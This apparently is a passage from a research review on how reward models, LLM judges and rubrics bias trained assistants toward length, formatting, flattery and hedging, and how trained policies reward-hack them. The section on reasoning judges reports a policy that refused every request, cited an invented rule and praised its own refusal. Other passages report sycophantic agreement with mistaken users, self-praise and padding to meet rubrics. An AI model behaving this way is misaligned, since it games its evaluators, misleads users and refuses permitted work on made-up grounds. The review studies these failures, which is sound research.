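In Soumik's test, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and the other three models favored the longer one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges with a different measure and found a length bias below 0.011 in all of them. It suggests that the problem has shrunk substantially over two generations of models, but warns against generalizing because it used one comparison prompt and one way of measuring length. Soumik's effects may have been so much larger because the pairs were designed to isolate padding.

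Formatting is a bigger problem for these judges than length. Two people who compared 30 of Soumik's pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. This is hard to reconcile with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people like structure about as much as reward models do. Both human samples are small, though, and the studies edited answers differently. Asking for a more structured answer can improve its organization, whereas adding markdown to the same content may only change how it looks.

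### Praise and agreement

Flattery covers at least two behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates praising the user from agreeing with a claim the model would otherwise reject. For example, a model might praise a worried parent for being attentive, or it might agree with the parent's false belief that antibiotics cure every fever, which could do real harm.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' edit was somewhere in between. They told GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language without going over the top. People chose the edited answer about half the time. The reward models favored it only slightly less often, but they disagreed with people on about 41% of pairs, so despite similar overall rates they often differed on when the flattery was welcome. The LLM judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who uses one of these judges as the reward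 would therefore reward validation that people don't particularly want.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the preference model used for Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant. In best-of-n sampling scored by this model, some forms of sycophancy increased as n grew. The paper also found that people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one.

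Newer reward models still favor answers that agree with a mistaken user. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could otherwise get right. The models then sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but one of the newer models reached 58%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt containing a misconception, and scored them with public reward models. For a significant portion of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

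The bias toward agreeing with users also seems harder to remove than length bias. Fein and colleagues reduced the effect of padding by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and subtracting it. When they tried the same method on agreement, reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or brought other trade-offs.

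There is less evidence about praise on its own. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted sycophantic phrases in part of a preference dataset and trained reward models on it. A standard reward model was then vulnerable to wrong answers that flattered the user. This shows that a reward model can learn to credit flattery if the data link it to preferred answers, but it doesn't show that ordinary data do so. Tests that insert praise of the person, such as "You are fantastic", may also miss the most common kind. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise from language models concerns what the user has produced, such as an essay or a plan.

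### Hedging, vagueness and disclaimers

Formulaic answers often sound cautious, but most of the evidence suggests that the reward discourages plain expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but I think".

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had an open reward model score plain, confident and doubtful replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and doubtful ones scored −1.86. By the preference formula given earlier, a gap as large as the one between the plain and doubtful averages means the plain reply would win more than 99% of the time. Confident replies also scored lower than plain ones, so the model was not simply rewarding expressions of certainty.

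Fein and colleagues tested the same DeBERTa model two years later alongside four newer ones, and the penalty had not faded. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the five reward models became on average 22.6 percentage points less likely to score it above a wrong answer. The DeBERTa model lost 9 points, and the newer ones lost between 23 and 31. The older model had less accuracy to lose, so the comparison doesn't prove that the penalty has grown.

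Some LLM judges also mark down answers that express doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test in which judges decide whether an answer is correct given a reference answer, so doubtful wording should not affect the decision. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were worded plainly, but 73.7% when they expressed doubt. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. The rate for Llama 3 70B fell by only three points, and GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the doubtful answers than of the plain ones.

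Human judges were almost unaffected, with 87.3% accuracy on plain answers and 87.0% on answers that expressed doubt. The comparison is slightly unfair to the LLM judges, because some of the added phrases were strongly worded. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a strict grader might reasonably treat as declining to answer.

A good assistant expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong and not otherwise, so a reward model should score confident wording higher on questions where confidence is justified. To test this, Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and measured whether each reward model favored higher confidence on the questions it could answer itself. The correlations ranged from about zero to 0.35. These reward models therefore give a policy some incentive to sound sure, but only a weak incentive to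 limit this to questions where confidence is justified.

A sentence can be vague without expressing doubt. For example, "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" sounds confident but gives little information. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, reward models often favored vague answers, so single-score training could plausibly make answers vaguer while making them sound more certain.

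None of these experiments tested boilerplate disclaimers, such as the line telling a parent that an answer is no substitute for professional advice. These disclaimers don't express doubt about any particular claim, so the penalty for "I'm not sure" may not apply to them. Rubrics are a more obvious explanation, since a stock warning can meet a safety criterion. Safety training with its own reward could also produce them. The single-score explanation has less support for repeated disclaimers than for the other habits people usually complain about in formulaic answers.

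### Where the preferences come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 examples from the Skywork data used to train their four reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

The reward models seem to have exaggerated the patterns they learned from such pairs. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. In ordinary data, a technical term may come with a better explanation. A reward model trained on that data may still score an answer higher for the term when an edit adds it without a better explanation.

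The preference data show an even smaller imbalance for hedges. Zhou and colleagues found phrases expressing doubt in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones in the datasets behind the reward model they tested. Annotators may dislike doubt slightly, even though EMBER's human judges ignored it, because their tasks differed. EMBER's judges had to say whether an answer was correct, while an annotator choosing between two answers can think both are correct and still prefer the one that sounds sure.

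Human choices are also a source of flattery, though an inconsistent one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A reward model that learned the average preference without learning when it applies would agree too often.

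To test whether different training data would change the scores, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add a habit, such as length or vagueness, to answers that annotators had already rejected. For each habit, they then trained the reward models further on several hundred pairs containing these edited answers. The preference for longer answers fell from about 60% to 45%, and the preference for vague ones fell by about 30 points, with almost no change on a general benchmark. But the average rate of disagreement with people only fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The reward models became less biased overall, but they were still not very good at telling which long or vague answers people would accept.

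A reward model can also learn a bias from a language model's preferences rather than from human annotators. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google language model guided by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted reward model gave it a positive weight. Because this reward model was a weighted list of named behaviours, the researchers could see the mistake and force the weight to be zero or negative. A reward model without such a list can have the same bias, but nobody can find it by reading the weights.

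Reward models may favor some features of style that have no simple name. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers from 24 language models was of one model's writing compared with a panel of others. Every reward model's scores rose or fell with this measure. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, though each reward model had some of 0.2 to 0.4. These are raw correlations, with the weakness described earlier, but they suggest that scores may favor the typical style of particular models, which would make answers sound alike even if nobody rewarded length or lists.

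### What if people like it?

Some of this may be legitimate, since a longer answer often does contain more of what the user needs, and headings help a reader who is looking for one fact. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges correctly preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues allow for this when they measure bias, expecting a good evaluator to favor length and structure about as often as people do.

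By that standard, the objection holds for structure in their data but not for length, jargon or vagueness. For LLM judges, it also fails for flattery.

But a legitimate preference can still produce formulaic answers. Suppose a reward model learned from its training data only that the structured answer wins 65.5% of the time. The preference formula turns that into a score gap of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, in favor of structured answers on every prompt. A policy that maximizes this score would structure every answer, even though annotators chose the unstructured one about a third of the time. A real reward model also sees the prompt and may learn when a list is unwelcome. But the annotators judged one pair at a time, so their choices don't show whether they would tire of seeing the same format in answer after answer.

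## Training runs against a single overall score

A biased evaluator doesn't guarantee a formulaic policy. Training may never reach the habits that the reward model favors, or the KL penalty may keep the policy too close to its starting point to adopt them. The direct test is to train a policy on a single score and compare its answers before and after training.

### How much of the reward is length

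In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran this test with 7-billion-parameter models in three settings. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, users' upvotes decided which technical answers from the StackExchange forums counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote two replies in each dialogue, one under instructions to be helpful and the other under instructions to be unhelpful, so nobody had to judge them. In each setting, the researchers fitted a reward model and trained a policy against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO.

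Answers became longer in all three settings. To see how much of the extra reward came with the extra length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared the trained and untrained models within each bucket:

gain at equal length = Σ n_b (r_b,after − r_b,before) / Σ n_b

Here n_b is the number of answers from both models in bucket b, and the two r terms are the models' average rewards in that bucket. A policy that wrote longer answers but did no better at any given length would have a gain of zero by this formula, even if its overall reward rose. On WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82, and the reward at equal length rose by 0.02.

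| Setting | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, trained on reward model | Win rate, trained on length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% is less certain than it looks, because answers on WebGPT grew so much that few of the trained model's answers fell in the same length bucket as the untrained model's. A second run with three times the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share of the gain that remained at equal length was 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Most of the gain still coincided with longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack may be the exception because its answers started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

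The calculation also counts everything that came with the extra length, including any useful content, as an effect of length. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative, and their next experiment used a reward that could not detect information.

### A reward for length alone

They replaced the reward model with a formula:

r(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and one twice as long scores 0. The score depends only on length, so a correct answer and a wrong one of the same length get the same reward.

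Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models then compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts (last two columns of the table). The policies trained on length did about as well as those trained on the reward model, with differences of one or two percentage points.

Singhal and colleagues tested whether the result arose simply because simulated annotators like long answers. They had the untrained model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD gave a similar result. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length. They suspect the KL penalty caused this change. A policy that pads its answers by repeating itself moves far from the untrained model, so the penalty may push it toward adding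 description instead. Without the penalty, answers in these two settings got longer still, and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

On WebGPT, training against the reward model produced answers of 230 tokens, nearly twice as long as the ones from the length formula, but gained only two percentage points in win rate. Most of the extra length seems to have improved the answers very little, at least by the simulated annotators' standard, and no list of criteria required it.

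### Bold text and lists

A policy can easily change the length and formatting of its answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied how a preference for bold text and lists passes from preference data into a reward model, and then into a policy.

They first deleted every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. For each feature, they tested the model on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had its bold text or list removed. The reward model scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of pairs, barely outside the range expected by chance, and the list version higher in 51%. The researchers then added pairs in which the formatted answer was the preferred one. When these made up 0.7% of the data, about 500 pairs at most, the figures rose to 88% for bold and 77.5% for lists. A fifth of that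 amount raised the list figure to 71.5%.

Zhang and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to select answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model, which already formatted heavily, with a reward model that had planted preferences for bold text and lists. As n grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

For their main training runs, they chose a version of Llama 3 that had no reward training and almost never used bold. They labelled its answers with the same doubly biased reward model. In ordinary (offline) DPO, the model writes all the answers before training starts, while in iterative DPO it writes new ones after each round of training.

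| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Another team's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Another team's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

A rough calculation shows why new answers matter so much. Each training pair came from the best and worst answers in a group of five to the same prompt. If 0.4% of answers contain bold, independently of one another, fewer than 2% of groups include a bold answer that the reward model could score highest. If 4% of answers contain bold, about 19% of groups do. Each round of iterative training therefore increases the share of groups with a bold answer in the next round, while under offline DPO that share stays below 2%.

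The obvious weakness of these runs is that Zhang and colleagues planted the bias themselves. The last two rows of the table partly address this. They cover models that two other teams trained from the same starting point, using reward models fitted to larger preference collections without the planted pairs. Lists increased by more than 20 percentage points in both, and bold increased a hundredfold in one. These teams' runs also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the planted pairs added.

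Offline DPO against the reward model trained without any formatted examples still made Llama 3's chat model use more bold and more lists, even though that reward model had shown no measurable preference for lists in the paired test. A likely reason is that answers with lists tend to have other features it rewards, such as thoroughness. If so, training can spread a habit even when the evaluator doesn't reward the habit itself, and the edit tests described earlier would miss this.

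Under iterative DPO, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. School maths accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, and coding scores barely changed. But AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge, and in the paired test, bold answers had an 89.5% win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, counting ties as half. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from better answers, but the benchmark can't separate that from the effect of formatting.

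### Judges that score from 0 to 9

Those experiments used small models and reward models that are now old. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the basic design with newer judges. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. They then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, against the smaller judges.

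The reward was not the whole number that the judge would print but its expected score:

s = Σ x p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the judge gives to score x. A judge that puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 returns 8.4. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers, and whole-number scores would often tie.

Some of the judges printed a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most policies trained against the judges that didn't reason eventually got the maximum score of 9 from them on held-out prompts, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Older reward models produced the same overoptimization curve. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the largest didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried.

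With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. From the two curves alone, the training looked like a success.

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found that all of them followed one template. Each answer refused the request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and praised the refusal as correct. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, and continued to do so after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against the pattern.

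The template also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with a baseline model's in the Arena-Hard benchmark. In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, and ranked above the much stronger Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, where the baseline was OpenAI's o3-mini, it scored only 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did much worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

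This is an extreme case of formulaic writing, since the shape of the answer no longer depends on the question. It differs from the formulaic answers that users complain about, which are long, friendly and full of bullet points. Some readers may like those answers, but nobody who asked for an essay would be satisfied with an invented reason for refusing. The run shows that training on one overall score can push a policy into a single template, but it gives little evidence about whether the usual template would be long, warm or heavily formatted.

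The benchmark reports results with and without an adjustment meant to discount stylistic features such as length and markdown, which hints at how much style mattered. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing with the adjustment and 85.6% without it, so it wasn't winning through length or formatting. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with a judge that compared answers in pairs, rewarding each answer by its average win rate against the others in its group. That policy scored 90.8% in creative writing with the adjustment and 99.2% without it. On the harder prompts, it scored 86.2% with the adjustment and 97.2% without it. Style probably contributed to those wins, alongside tricks such as repeated self-praise and invented additions to the user's request.

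A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict how well it would work in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the best judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the smaller of the two main reasoning judges scored 85.9. Yet the gold score rose in training against the reasoning judge and fell in training against the other. Two more judges, which learned to reason without seeing the gold judge's own reasoning, scored 85.1 and 86.0, and the gold score fell in training against them too. The test answers came from ordinary models, while a policy in training soon writes answers that no ordinary model would.

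### The same judge with a rubric

Liu and colleagues also gave a rubric to a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason. For each prompt, the gold judge wrote a numbered list of criteria based on the user's request and the general scoring rules. The non-reasoning judge received this list both during its own training and when it was used to train the policies. It still returned a single number from 0 to 9, so this was implicit aggregation.

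The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before any training as a judge, and from 87.8 to 89.7 after training. But the policies behaved much as they had without rubrics, with the training score rising and the gold score eventually falling.

This comes close to the fair control described earlier, since both arms used the same base judge, starting policies and optimizer. The rubric arm had an advantage, because its criteria came from the gold judge that later graded the results. Liu and colleagues describe similar reward hacking in both arms, as the proxy hypothesis predicts. The rubric arm should have done clearly worse if breaking quality into a list of criteria did serious damage, and clearly better if missing information were the main problem with a bare score.

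The comparison has limits. When both arms hack the reward severely, a moderate difference between them is hard to see. The comparison also used the gold judge's score, which had already proved easy to fool, and didn't measure the style of the answers. And because the judge never added up separate verdicts, the result doesn't show whether adding them up is harmful.

Liu and colleagues note that the scoring prompt for their "bare" score also contains rules. The judge should put precise execution of the request first, and then consider helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. It should mark down answers that contain more or less than the user asked for, and treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers added the last rule because policies in their early experiments had produced such answers. The rules are the same for every prompt, so this still counts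 as a single-score reward in the sense used here. But the rule against giving more than the user asked for directly discourages padding, so these runs are a poor test of whether answers would grow longer without that rule.

### Taking length out of the reward

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to limit answer length during PPO, including a penalty on long answers, a stronger KL penalty and leaving long answers out of the updates. Most of these made answers shorter than ordinary PPO did, but the answers were always longer than the untrained model's, and the reward was always lower. Penalizing length worked only on RLCD, and in the other two settings the policy's reward did not improve. If length were the only problem, the policy should still have improved in other ways once length was removed from the reward.

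They had more success on Stack by changing the preference data. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference in only 55.7% to 63.1% of pairs, depending on the setting. Yet the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was between 0.55 and 0.72. The reward models learned very little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favored the longer answer.

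Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data so that preferred answers were as often longer as shorter. On Stack, this removed the correlation. The resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the untrained model. The simulated annotators preferred its answers to the ordinary PPO policy's 57% of the time. Training on a single score can therefore make answers shorter. But on RLCD the correlation hardly changed, and on WebGPT the reward model did little better than guessing.

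Later methods change the reward model. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one kept uncorrelated with length, and discards the length output before training the policy. The paper reports that this almost eliminates the correlation between reward and length and produces a better policy. Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, point out that the relationship between length and reward may not be linear. They fit a small model to the curve and use it to separate length from the reward.

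Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by length and add a term to the reward model's training loss:

loss = preference loss + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

P_m is the distribution of the reward model's outputs in bin m. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are, and the sum runs over pairs of bins. A large λ forces the reward model to give short and long answers similar distributions of scores. This would be a mistake if the longer answers in the data were better, so Wang and colleagues also tried a version that applies the term separately to preferred and rejected answers. Policies trained with either version had higher win rates than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

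These corrections work only on features that researchers have named beforehand, so other habits can survive. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model whose developers had used extra training data to reduce several biases, including length. Before that training, the model favored bold text in 95.5% of pairs and lists in 68.5%. Afterwards, the rate for bold text fell to 77.5%, but the rate for lists rose to 84%.

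Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN's two outputs to bold text and lists, and brought the reward model's preference for each down to between 50% and 53% with little loss of accuracy. They used this reward model to re-rank existing models but did not train a policy with it, so it is unclear which habit a policy would develop next.

Researchers can also watch for new habits as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a judge checks the policy's replies against penalties and lowers the reward model's score for each one a reply triggers. The paper also tests whether longer conversations, where the policy has to continue from its own earlier replies, would discourage bad habits without penalties. The policy still exploited the same patterns as in single replies.

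### Praise and hedging

Training runs provide much less evidence about praise and agreement. Wang and colleagues altered their data so that 80% of preferred answers to one set of questions began with "Yes, you are right." In each prompt, the user had suggested the correct answer but sounded unsure, so the agreement was formulaic but correct. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, the trained model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. With the two versions of their corrected reward model, the figures were 62.6% and 19.8%.

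The choice of reward model affected whether the habit survived. But the experiment doesn't show that the habit grew, because the policy had already picked up the phrase from earlier training on the preferred answers, and Wang and colleagues give no figure from before PPO. The best-of-n results for Claude 2's preference model, where some forms of sycophancy increased with n, are closer to showing growth, but they come from selecting among answers rather than training a policy.

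The nearest example of hedging comes from a search engine. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites users' video searches and gets its reward from a learned relevance score. In a pilot run, the model began adding "hedging clauses" that named several things the user might want, because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries with more matching keywords. This kind of hedging resembles the broad coverage that critics blame on rubrics, but it is different from adding disclaimers or phrases like "I'm not sure" to a chat answer.

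These experiments show that two of the four habits, length and formatting, grow under single-score training. The evidence for length is stronger because it comes from three settings with ordinary reward models. Most of the controlled runs on formatting used a planted bias, although the largest increases in both bold and lists came from other teams' runs without one. Growth in praise and agreement is inferred from evaluators that favor them, and best-of-n selection supports the inference. For hedging, the inference is that single-score training should make plain expressions of doubt rarer, because most of the reward models and judges in the earlier tests gave them lower scores. Those tests did not cover boilerplate disclaimers, so they support no inference about whether disclaimers grow.

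## Training runs against lists of criteria

Disclaimers, which the single-score experiments didn't test, do become more common under rubric training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. Its answers initially met 25.6% of the criteria that gave credit for a disclaimer. By the end of training they met 60.4%, a larger improvement than for any other kind of criterion.

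### Better with the list, worse without it

The prompts' criteria came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. During GRPO training, gpt-oss-120b checked responses against the criteria, and the reward was the sum of its verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues kept three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) out of training to serve as gold judges.

When the gold judges could see the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric (the changes come from unrounded figures):

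| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges without the rubric still had instructions, which may have led them to give box-ticking answers lower marks. Their prompt listed the first five qualities in the table and included an instruction to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The correctness scale also used the number of false claims, so a longer answer would get a lower mark than a shorter one even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong.

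*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a second check, in which two judges compared answers without a rubric. When the model had been trained on medical rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained version in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did in 93.6%. In science the judges disagreed almost completely, preferring the untrained version in 1.2% and 90.3% of pairs respectively. Both leaned toward the trained model in dialogue, and in writing they almost never chose the untrained one. Judges often like long, structured answers, so the writing result may overstate the trained model's quality. Even so, the results don't support a claim that rubric training makes answers worse in every field.

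The loss was also smaller when Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical model on HealthBench questions. Its overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02, and its conciseness rating by 1.38 instead of 2.91. They connect the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. But the model did not train on those criteria, and the judges who gave these ratings did not see them, so the questions are a more likely explanation.

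### What the criteria rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and more than half of that weight was for specific assertions, such as a statement about how blood volume changes in pregnancy. Absence-based criteria carried 8.6%. These give credit for avoiding something, such as invented eligibility rules, or require the judge to check that the answer contains no errors.

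Over training, the share of presence-based criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Across answers to the same prompt at different points in training, length had a correlation of 0.53 with the presence-based criteria met and essentially none with the absence-based criteria met.

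Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The additional errors seem to have come mainly from answers making more claims.

The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria when its instructions included them. It scored 0.75 by the gold judges' unanimous verdicts with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. The model did not see the rubric during training, which fits the earlier argument that a policy gains reward by covering whatever a rubric might contain.

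Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They trained only once in each configuration, and they did not reweight the criteria or add any against padding to see whether the answers changed. They also did not train a matching policy on a single score, so the experiment can't show how much longer the answers would have become without a rubric.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

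A policy can raise its rubric score without improving its answers if the judge makes mistakes or the rubric is incomplete. Suppose a criterion for the fever question requires an answer to advise immediate care for a baby under three months and to give a reason. One answer says only "Young babies should see a doctor," and the judge wrongly marks the criterion as met. A better judge would not make this mistake.

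Suppose another answer meets every criterion but also recommends a cough syrup that is unsafe for infants. If no criterion covers cough medicine, even a perfect judge must give the answer full marks, so this problem, unlike the first, comes from what the list leaves out.

To measure the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit:

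exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge has newly given credit for it, and J is 1 if all three gold judges reject that credit. With GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper and less accurate training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The judge made three kinds of mistakes, each about equally often. In 36% of cases, it gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In the others, it credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related statement in place of the required one. Splitting criteria more finely should reduce the first kind of mistake, so about a third of these cases are no reason to avoid itemization.

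Changing the judge also had a large effect on quality. By GPT-5.4's ratings without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, the loss shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. With the same criteria and weighted sum, the better judge removed 58% of the loss in medicine and 81% in science.

Missing criteria probably explain some of the remaining loss, but the qualities they leave out need not be hard to write down. In these examples, a criterion against unsafe medicines or needless length would fill the gap, though other gaps might remain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies implies that a single score can omit things too.

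### A fixed target

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rubric becomes easier to exploit because it stays the same throughout training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on RubricHub's medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the Qwen model's answers to the hardest HealthBench questions.

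The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. Meanwhile, the training judge's score rose to 72%. In a science run, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

Some of this formatting earned credit directly. One science question in the training data asks for the probability that a die shows a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. Its rubric gives credit for at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. A medical question asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its rubric gives credit for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and using two names for the condition at least twice each. It also gives credit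 for a brief, direct statement. These are poor criteria, and a developer could delete them and still score answers against a list of criteria.

Yang and colleagues emphasize that generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in the rubrics for many prompts. A bulleted summary at the top of every answer can then earn credit across all those prompts at every step. To make such shortcuts less reliable, the researchers randomly dropped some criteria from the reward each time:

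r(x, y) = Σ mⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ mⱼ wⱼ

The new term mⱼ is 1 if the reward keeps criterion j and 0 otherwise. The reward uses the same reduced rubric for all 16 answers in a GRPO group, so their scores remain comparable.

Dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The scores still declined, but more slowly. By step 600, the science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

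The criteria were still separate and the reward still added up their verdicts, so the improvement came from varying the target. A fixed reward model can also reward the same shortcut at every step, which may partly explain why Gao and colleagues saw a decline without any rubric. But randomly dropping criteria can also make the policy rely less on individual ones, which matters only when the reward credits them separately. The result therefore supports the view that both the fixed target and itemized scoring play a role.

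Dropping criteria may work by making the benefit of relying on any one of them noisier. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by four points on a single criterion, while another beats it by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being kept, both answers have an average advantage of two points before GRPO rescales the scores. But the first answer's advantage is either zero or four, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

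Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of randomly dropping criteria. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the field and model size.

Most settings were run only once, and one of the few repeats gives reason for caution. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. The run with the full rubric averaged 23.2%, so one of the two runs showed a clear gain and the other showed none. The 7-point improvement in science is harder to explain by variation of this size.

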